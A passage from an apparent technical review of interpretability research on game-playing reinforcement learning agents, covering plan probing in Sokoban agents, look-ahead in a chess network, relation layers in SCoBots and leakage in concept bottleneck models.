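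*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the agent's activations encode two concepts for each square of the board. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't. The second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or again "never". Linear probes predicted both concepts far better from the activations than from the observation of the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares often traced a path from each box to a target.

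The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. To redirect it, they added the probe's "never" direction to the activations at squares on the short route, and the appropriate movement direction where the long route begins. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random directions of similar length. These are the success rates, in per cent:

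| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe direction | Agent's route: random direction | Box's route: probe direction | Box's route: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random directions succeeded surprisingly often, and their results for the agent's route varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 points. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. Without the random directions as a control, all of the 94.6 per cent in layer 1 would have looked like evidence that the probe had found the agent's plan. The strongest evidence for the box plan comes from layer 3, where random directions almost never worked. The 200 levels of each type came from 25 designs that the researchers had rotated and reflected, so the sample is smaller than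 it looks.

These edits changed a planned movement at a fixed square, such as "push the box right from here". Such a plan depends on relations, since the agent has to stand to the left of a box to push it right. But the experiment does not show how the network computes the plan from the positions of the box, the target and the walls.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) came closer to answering that question by examining the policy's weights. They could read the plan without probes because individual channels represent it. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means a box will move right from there. They identified 59 channels that hold parts of the plan and 37 that do not.

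To ablate a channel without producing unfamiliar activations, the researchers erased its stored value from the previous step but let the network compute a new one from the current observation. The channel therefore kept roughly normal activations but lost its long-term memory. Ablating the 59 plan channels this way reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while ablating the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Because there are more plan channels, the researchers also ablated a random 37 of them, which still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent.

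They also edited the channels to make the agent choose a different next move. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for editing along a probe's direction. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. The researchers think the probes did worse because they also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. A failed edit along a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that the policy ignores the concept.

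The network connects a box to a target using small grids of weights that copy activity in the "right" channel from one square to its neighbour. They extend the path forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. The network applies the same weights at every square, so it uses the relation "next to, on the right" in the same way everywhere on the board. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 kept long paths from fading and let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

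The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes between a box and a target because the path along it connects first, not because the network compares their lengths. The researchers used this fact to make the agent take the longer route. They also think the network estimates future reward by counting the active squares in the plan channels. If so, a linear probe could recover the length of a route by adding up those activations, but the choice between routes would not depend on that total. Someone using the probe could therefore decode the distance correctly, and be right that it affects what the policy does, but be wrong about how.

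### Lines on a chessboard

The clearest internal example of alignment comes from chess, where a rook can move only to squares in its own row or column. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network of Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero, without the search that normally accompanies it. The network is a transformer with one token for each of the 64 squares, so its attention weights connect pairs of squares.

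Researchers found that 22 of the network's 360 attention heads follow a knight's moves, 27 follow a bishop's and 29 follow a rook's. From a given square, a rook head attends mainly to squares that a rook could reach, which are aligned with that square to within less than one square. Nobody labelled these relations for the network, but it may have memorized which squares are connected instead of learning to compare coordinates, because a chessboard has only 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs of squares. Pong's grid of heights has about six times as many combinations.

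Jenner and colleagues tested what the network does with such connections, using puzzles with a single winning move. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that greatly altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the changed board into the original, one square at a time. The choice of change matters because one that strongly affected both networks would also have revealed many simpler mechanisms.

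In the network's tenth layer, the square where the player's next piece would land after the opponent's reply was unusually important. Patching it reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the changed square and the first move's destination, the next most influential square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

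One attention head carries information from that future square to the square where the first move lands. Setting the attention weight between these two squares to 0 reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to 0 had a much smaller effect, so general damage to the head cannot explain the result. The edit removed a connection between two squares, but these were the destinations of two moves in a plan and didn't have to be aligned.

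The rook, bishop and knight heads are the better test of a spatial relation. Jenner and colleagues disabled only the connections that lead out of the future square, and only in the heads that match the piece landing there. They conclude that these heads appear to help the network work out what the piece could do next. Each disabled connection relates two squares, one of which holds a piece only in an imagined future position.

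Because the puzzles were selected, the results show what the network can do, not what it usually does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the look-ahead varies greatly with the position. In some positions, the network processes information about the board up to seven moves ahead and about several possible lines of play.

### When a network computes a relation but plays something else

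Another way to test whether a policy uses a relation is to compare what its network encodes with how it plays. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) does this for an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex on a 9-by-9 board. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. Beginners learn to form bridges, which are pairs of non-adjacent stones that share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the player can take the other and join the stones. A bridge is therefore a relation between two stones at a fixed offset, and it calls for a specific reply.

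The study uses probes to test whether the network encodes such concepts and behavioural tests to check whether the agent plays accordingly. Even if the agent encodes bridges and completes them, the encoding may not produce the reply. The policy could complete a bridge by matching a local pattern of stones, while a separate part of the network encodes bridges for another purpose. Showing that the encoding produces the reply would require editing the encoding, for example by patching in activations from a board where one stone is a cell further away.

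In some chess puzzles, the network apparently computes the right move but plays a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, which it calls forgotten puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead fails there or works normally and is overridden. It concludes that the network's learned priors, its general preferences about moves, override the look-ahead.

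The same could happen in Pong. A network might accurately compute the distance between the ball and its own paddle, but still move according to the opponent's paddle whenever the two cues require different moves. A probe for the distance would succeed even when the opponent stopped moving. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction might also move the paddle in ordinary play, when both cues agree and a small push can change the decision. Testing whether the policy uses the distance would therefore require intervening while the opponent is standing still, when following the ball and following the opponent require different moves.

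## What does an explicit relation layer gain, and what does it cost?

An explicit relation layer avoids most of this investigation. The distance between the paddle and the ball is one of the policy's inputs, so researchers don't have to search the activations for it. They can see how the policy's choices depend on that distance, and they can remove it. But the designer has to supply object positions and a list of relations. The layer may also lower the policy's score, and the policy can sometimes bypass it.

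### Reading one decision

In Skiing, the player steers downhill between pairs of flags. The Skiing tree from Delfosse and colleagues steers right if the signed distance to the left flag exceeds 15 pixels. If the skier is at x = 60 and the flag is at x = 80, the signed distance is 20, so the tree steers right. Moving the skier to x = 70 would reduce the distance to 10, and the tree would take a different branch. A person can check that the test compares sensible objects and find the exact point where the decision changes without running the game.

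The path through the tree is the computation that chose the tree's move, whereas an importance map is an estimate researchers make afterwards. But the tree imitates a network, and where the imitation is poor, reading the tree reveals little about how the network plays.

### Taking concepts away

The layer also lets a user decide what the policy may use, which Delfosse and colleagues call pruning. The user can remove an object, one of its properties, a relation function (either entirely or for one pair of objects), or an action that does nothing useful.

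Their choices show which relations people expect to matter. They kept the distance along each axis in every game except Seaquest, and removed straight-line distance from every game. They kept the midpoint between two objects only in Skiing, where the skier has to pass between two flags. They also removed colour from every game, although they note that a Ms. Pac-Man player would need it to tell vulnerable ghosts from dangerous ones.

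Such judgements can be wrong. In Boxing, the researchers removed previous positions, speeds and velocities, so the guided agent could tell where the fighters were but not how they were moving. It scored 69.0 on average, compared with 97.1 for the unguided agent. The missing movement information may explain the lower score, though they did not test this.

### Rewards built from the layer's entries

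A designer can also use the layer's entries to write extra rewards. Each reward is a weighted sum, R = Σ α_g·g, where g is an entry such as a distance and α_g is a weight the designer chooses. In Pong, for example, the extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball puts a negative weight on the distance between them.

In Skiing, the game's reward is hard to learn from. The agent loses between 3 and 7 points at every step, depending on how much time has passed, and receives a large reward at the end that depends on how many gates it passed. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between them, where it could keep collecting that reward. They then added a second reward for downhill speed, and the guided agent reached −6,530. Random play scores −17,098 and a human scores −4,336, so the agent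 closed about 83 per cent of the gap between random and human play.

In Kangaroo, the extra reward was meant to stop agents from punching monkeys for points instead of climbing to the captured joey. The researchers describe it as based on the distance to the joey, but their published code never uses the joey's position. The code rewards moving left on some platforms and right on others, plus a fifth as much per pixel for moving up. This reward depends on the designer's knowledge of the level's layout, not on a relation between two objects. The guided agents did complete the level.

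Neither reward requires the policy to have a relation layer. The training program calculates the rewards and the finished policy runs without them, so researchers could also use them to train an agent that plays from pixels. Delfosse and colleagues gave them only to the guided SCoBots agents. Their results in Skiing and Kangaroo therefore show what a well-chosen reward can do, but are weak evidence about the relation layer.

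### Do the agents lose points?

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as deep agents in all nine games and slightly better in five. The table gives average scores over three training runs. "Deep" agents play from pixels, and v4 and v5 are two versions of the Atari settings:

| Game | SCoBots, unguided, v5 | SCoBots, guided, v5 | Deep, v5 | Deep, v4 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
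| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 51.4 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 99.5 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 | −4,336 |
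| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.3 |

Under v5, the conclusion roughly holds for the better of the two SCoBots agents in each game. In Boxing, the unguided agent beat the deep one, but the guided agent was 21 points behind it. Some other scores are odd. In Skiing, the unguided and deep agents have exactly the same average and spread, so both may have settled on the same fixed behaviour. In Tennis, the guided agents scored exactly 0 with no variation, which could mean they avoided playing out the points.

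The deep agents' v4 scores were twice the SCoBots scores in Asterix and more than three times as high in Kangaroo. But there are no SCoBots results for v4, so we don't know whether their scores would have risen too.

The two versions also differ in several ways at once. Under v5, the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, which makes it harder to control. The v4 agents also trained with reward clipping, a standard technique that limits the size of large rewards. SCoBots trained without clipping, so the researchers did not clip the deep agents' rewards under v5 either, to keep the comparison equal.

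That may have put the deep agents at a disadvantage. They scored about the same under v4 and v5 in games that award one point at a time, such as Pong and Freeway, where clipping changes little. The big differences are in Asterix and Kangaroo, where single events bring many points. So some of the SCoBots' lead in these two games may come from how the deep agents trained rather than from object lists and relations.

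The published table does not show whether its SCoBots scores come from the networks or from the trees distilled from them. This matters because the relation layer and the tree are separate constraints that can lower scores by different amounts. For networks, the layer seems to lower scores very little, since removing it made a significant difference in only one game.

### Which step loses the points?

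*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) measures the steps separately. It presents the first SCoBots agent that starts from pixels, using a detector that learns to find objects without labels. A network then learns to play from the relations, and an algorithm called ECLAIRE turns this network into a set of rules. Each rule combines several tests, each on a single input, such as "if this distance is above 10 and that speed is below 2, move up". All the rules that apply to a state vote on the move.

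The researchers tried every combination of exact or detected objects with a network or a set of rules. These are the scores for networks with two hidden layers, with all concepts and after pruning:

| Policy | Pong, all concepts | Pong, pruned | Boxing, all concepts | Boxing, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, exact objects | 17.4 | 19.0 | 93.0 | 78.8 |
| Rules, exact objects | 4.8 | 15.0 | 91.2 | 67.2 |
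| Network, detected objects | 16.8 | 16.8 | 65.0 | 39.8 |
| Rules, detected objects | −7.6 | 14.4 | 51.8 | 37.8 |

Deep agents that play from pixels scored 16.4 in Pong and 90.3 in Boxing. The networks did slightly better when given exact objects and all concepts, which again suggests that the relation layer does little harm to performance.

The other two steps lowered scores mainly in different games. With all concepts, turning the network into rules lowered the score by 12.6 points in Pong but only 1.8 in Boxing. Replacing exact objects with detected ones lowered the network's score by 0.6 points in Pong and 28 in Boxing. When the network had only one hidden layer, extracting the rules lowered the Pong score with all concepts from 17.0 to −15.8.

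Pruning greatly improved the Pong rules but made the Boxing agents worse, as it did for Delfosse and colleagues. These comparisons are rough because each score is an average over only five episodes, and the reported spreads measure variation between episodes, not between training runs.

The rules were also hard to read. Grandien and colleagues report that there were many rules with long conditions, and that different rules could recommend different moves in the same state. Replacing a network with such rules may lower the score without making the policy much easier to understand.

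A relation layer also passes on any mistakes the detector makes. In a test on Skiing, the detector labelled many trees as the player, which would corrupt every distance measured from the skier. When the detector misses an object, the system fills in zeros. If a zero replaces a signed distance, a missing ball looks the same as a ball level with the paddle.

### Too many pairs, and relations nobody listed

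With n objects there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the layer may calculate several relations for each. The three moving objects in Pong make 3 pairs, while 20 objects would make 190. Delfosse and colleagues calculated these values one after another on an ordinary processor at every step of the game, and the training times show the effect:

| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
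| Pong | 7 h 41 min | 5 h 42 min | 10 h 55 min |
| Kangaroo | 21 h 21 min | 6 h 1 min | 10 h 43 min |
| Seaquest | 25 h 12 min | 8 h 53 min | 10 h 51 min |
| Average of nine games | 12 h 27 min | 7 h 35 min | 10 h 47 min |

Pruning cut training time in Seaquest by almost two thirds, but a person first had to choose which relations to drop, and in Seaquest chose to drop all of them. The researchers expect that better programming would also help, for example by running the calculations on graphics processors. However, the training times exclude most of the time it would take to detect objects, because the agents got their object lists from OCAtari.

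A long list of relations can still omit the one that matters. In Ms. Pac-Man, where Derstroff and colleagues' agents failed on a new maze, the right response to a ghost depends on the walls. If the layer contains only distances and velocities, its values can be the same whether or not a wall separates the player from the ghost, so a policy that receives only those values has to make the same move in both cases. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding a route-finding algorithm to supply the length of the path through the maze, but someone first has to notice that this relation is missing.

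### Can a policy use relations that the layer doesn't name?

The entries of a relation layer are the network's inputs, and a network can combine them. In Pong, suppose a designer wants to stop the policy from comparing the two paddles, so they delete the distance between the player's paddle and the opponent's. If the layer still includes the distance from the player to the ball and from the ball to the opponent, the network can add them:

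(y_p − y_b) + (y_b − y_o) = y_p − y_o

With the player's paddle at 120, the ball at 104 and the opponent at 100, the player-ball and ball-opponent distances add up to 16 + 4 = 20, which is the deleted player-opponent distance. A single unit with two equal weights can compute this sum. The midpoint function offers another way to recover the distance, because it gives the opponent's position as y_o = 2m − y_b, where m is the midpoint between the ball and the opponent.

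Deleting one relation is therefore not enough. Delfosse and colleagues mention this kind of pruning as an option, but their guided Pong agent received no information about the opponent, so it could use neither route.

When the network also receives raw positions, it can compute any relation between the objects itself. The guided Seaquest agent is an extreme case. It received no relations, so any distance its network used had to be implicit. An axis-aligned tree distilled from such a network can express a distance only as a staircase of thresholds, which a reader may not recognize as a distance.

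### How a named unit can carry other information

A SCoBots distance is always one coordinate minus another, so it carries no other information, but the exact value of a learned concept unit can, as with the bone-spur unit. For example, a unit trained to indicate whether the paddle and the ball are aligned might output 2.6 when the ball is slightly above the paddle and 3.4 when it is slightly below. A person would read both values as "aligned", but the policy can use the difference to choose which way to move.

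Researchers call this leakage. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace it to how these models are trained. The usual penalty requires only that the concept be predictable from the unit, so in principle a unit could encode the whole image and still satisfy it.

Their remedy is to add a second penalty in the opposite direction, so that the unit's value can be predicted from the concept. Each concept value gets a fixed target, which is +3 or −3 for a yes-or-no concept and three times the concept's value for a graded one. The penalty is proportional to (z − t)², where z is the unit's output and t is the target. Training also adds random noise to the output, which helps mask small differences. In the Pong example, the penalty would pull both 2.6 and 3.4 towards 3.

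They tested this on image classification, not on reinforcement learning. To measure leakage, they chose properties of the images that were not among the concepts, then asked how much of the uncertainty about these properties the layer removes for someone who already knows all the concepts. Zero means no leakage. In MPI3D, a set of images of objects that vary in a few known ways, the task was to name the object's shape. CIFAR-10 contains everyday objects and animals, and CUB is the set of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. All values are percentages:

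| Model | MPI3D: leakage | MPI3D: accuracy | CIFAR-10: leakage | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CUB: leakage | CUB: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 35.0 | 100.0 | 19.8 | 72.1 | 3.8 | 77.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1 | 99.9 | 18.5 | 73.8 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| With weak extra penalty | 10.7 | 92.7 | 18.0 | 72.4 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| With medium extra penalty | 6.7 | 46.0 | 18.1 | 70.8 | 2.8 | 77.4 |
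| With strong extra penalty | 0.0 | 24.9 | 17.6 | 70.5 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

On MPI3D, the ordinary concept bottleneck identified the shape almost perfectly, although none of its concepts described shape. With the strong penalty, accuracy fell to about 25 per cent. Two other designs, which pass on only yes-or-no concept values, reached 24 per cent. The concepts alone therefore apparently support an accuracy of about 25 per cent, and the ordinary model must have obtained the rest through units labelled as other concepts. So a good score from a learned concept layer is not evidence that the named concepts are sufficient for the task.

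On CIFAR-10, however, even the strong penalty removed little of the leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing it completely is difficult for such varied images.

Leakage also makes it harder to correct a model by hand. When the researchers replaced several of an ordinary model's concept values with the correct ones, its errors sometimes increased. Overwriting a unit corrects the concept but also erases any other information the unit held. An agent could fail the same way if someone corrected its "aligned" unit to exactly 3 and erased the information about which way to move.

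### Openly letting information past the layer

Since a list of concepts is rarely complete, some designers add a side channel, which carries information to the final decision without passing it through the named concepts. According to Delfosse and colleagues, Zabounidis and colleagues (2023) gave agents in a multi-agent setting an optional side channel that carries unnamed numbers. SCoBots omit such a channel. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding one extra unit for the information that the concepts miss, so that each named unit can encode only its own concept.

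An open side channel has an advantage over leakage because researchers know where the extra information is. They can replace the channel's values with their averages and measure how far the score falls. It is just as important to test the named relations by replacing them with relations from randomly chosen frames. If the policy plays equally well after that change, it isn't using the named relations, even if they look sensible.

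### Choosing concepts by the decisions they separate

An algorithm can do part of the designer's work if it can tell which concepts a policy needs. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) start from the problem in the Ms. Pac-Man example. A policy that receives only concepts has to treat two states alike if all their concepts are the same, so a concept is useful if it separates states that require different actions.

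They make this precise with action values. Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ. The distance between two states is the largest difference between their Q values across all actions. For a given set of concepts, the error ε is the largest distance between any two states that the concepts do not distinguish. The loss from using only these concepts is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

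This guarantee is weak in practice because the limit is 20,000 times ε when γ is 0.99, a common value. The researchers also prove that their algorithm finds the set with the smallest ε, but the proof depends on a constraint they dropped in their experiments because the algorithm worked better without it.

The DRS algorithm records the states that a trained policy without a bottleneck visits. It then picks a fixed number of concepts to minimize the total distance between states that those concepts don't separate. In Pong, it chose from 228 yes-or-no concepts, including some that compare the heights of the paddle and the ball. Suppose the ball is at 104 in two states, while the paddle is at 120 in one and 90 in the other. The two states call for opposite moves, but "the ball is above the middle of the screen" has the same value in both. "The ball is above the paddle" is true in only one, so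 it separates them.

The researchers kept a quarter of the candidates in each task. With perfect concept values, DRS did better than three simpler selection methods in four of five tasks. Its lead over the best of them ranged from 5 per cent in Boxing to 159 per cent in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. It did poorly in Pong with perfect values, but well when a network had to predict the concepts from images.

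These comparisons are between bottlenecks, so they show the value of choosing good concepts but not how much performance a policy loses by having a bottleneck. Other results give some idea of that loss. On a scale where 100 is the highest possible reward, CartPole policies with only two concepts reached at most 38. In MiniGrid, where the agent needs a key to open a door, policies reached 93 with concept predictors that were right 95 per cent of the time. In Pong, the same accuracy was not enough for good play.

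Leakage is also possible in these policies. When a network predicts the concepts, Raman and colleagues pass its raw scores to the policy instead of rounding them to yes or no, to preserve information. Scores of 0.2 and 6 for "the ball is above the paddle" both mean yes, but the policy could learn that the ball is further away when the score is 6. Comparing each policy with one that receives rounded values would show how much it gains from the extra information.

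### Discovering concepts instead of naming them

*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) does not use a list of concepts. It trains an ordinary agent, records the activations of the agent's image network during play, and sorts them into 64 clusters of similar states. A new policy then receives only the number of the current cluster. This bottleneck is stricter than most because no graded value can carry extra information. But the clusters have no names, so a person still has to work out what each one means.

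On a 7-by-7 Go board, the bottleneck did not seem to hurt performance. Against a standard Go program, a PPO agent won 99.1 per cent of its games with the bottleneck and 98.5 per cent without it. A weaker DQN agent won 64.1 per cent with it and 54.5 per cent without it. This gap probably arose because the DQN agent without the bottleneck was still making occasional random moves.

However, winning these games takes very little information. One policy that ignored the board and always produced the same output won 97.2 per cent of them, so the results hardly test whether 64 clusters can hold the information a good player needs.

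Pravetz also tested whether the clusters cause the agent's moves. In 500 states, he replaced the cluster number with each of five others, and the move changed in 69.4 per cent of cases. But the policy receives nothing else about the board, except perhaps which moves are legal, so the cluster must determine its choice. The test therefore mostly measures how often two clusters lead to the same move.

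A second, more useful test replaced the agent's moves in one cluster at a time with random legal ones. It showed that the frequency of a concept is a poor guide to its importance. Disrupting cluster 47, the most common at 33 per cent of states, reduced the win rate only from 100 to 90.6 per cent. Disrupting cluster 16, which covered 15.4 per cent of states, reduced it to 51.8 per cent.

In the Atari game Breakout, the same method failed. The PPO agent's average reward per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, and the DQN agent's from 9.8 to 0.5, compared with 0.3 for random play. Pravetz explains that the right move depends on the ball's speed and direction, which the clusters don't capture.

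The clusters may also be too coarse to represent positions. Suppose the paddle and the ball each have a range of 156 pixels, as in Pong, and the 64 clusters divide the possible combinations into an 8-by-8 grid. Each cell then covers almost 20 pixels of each object's range, and when both objects are within the same 20 pixels, the policy can't tell which way to move. If the clusters divided up the signed distance instead, each would cover only about 5 pixels, making the bottleneck far more useful at the same capacity. The method doesn't favour this second arrangement, because it groups states by the overall similarity of their activations, not by the relation between two objects.

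### Learning what "left of" means

A third approach keeps the relation names but lets the agent learn their meaning. In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2025) point out that the same relation has to be calculated differently in different games. In Kangaroo, being "left of" a ladder matters only if the kangaroo is on the same platform as the ladder. In Seaquest, the submarine can be left of a diver at any depth. In Skiing, the skier's position is measured from the midpoint between two flags. An earlier system, BlendRL, needed a person to program each of these versions.

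GRAIL's policy includes rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". A small trainable function takes the two objects as input and returns a number for how strongly "left of" applies. A large language model supplies a generic version of the relation as a starting point. Training adds a term to the PPO objective that rewards the function for staying close to this generic version, while the game's reward pushes it towards whatever helps the agent play.

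The extra term is necessary because, as Shindo and colleagues observe, functions learned from reward alone often have meanings that are poor or impossible to interpret. Implicit relations can have the same problem, since reward can lead a network to compute something useful about two objects that doesn't match any relation people have a name for.

In simplified versions of Kangaroo, Seaquest and Skiing, GRAIL matched or outperformed agents with hand-made relations. In the full games, the researchers found a trade-off between collecting reward and completing each game's larger goal.

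The learned relations can also differ from what their names suggest. In Kangaroo, "left of" is active in horizontal bands along the platforms, as one would expect. In Skiing, the active region extends diagonally above each flag, because the skier has to start turning well before reaching the flag. Someone who read the rule "if left of the flag, go right" as comparing only horizontal positions would misunderstand it, and would have to plot where the function is active to see what the rule does.

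GRAIL also inherits an ordinary neural network from BlendRL, which is used alongside the rules to choose moves. A high score could therefore come partly from relations that this network computes on its own. Testing the rules with the network switched off would show how much of the score depends on the named relations.
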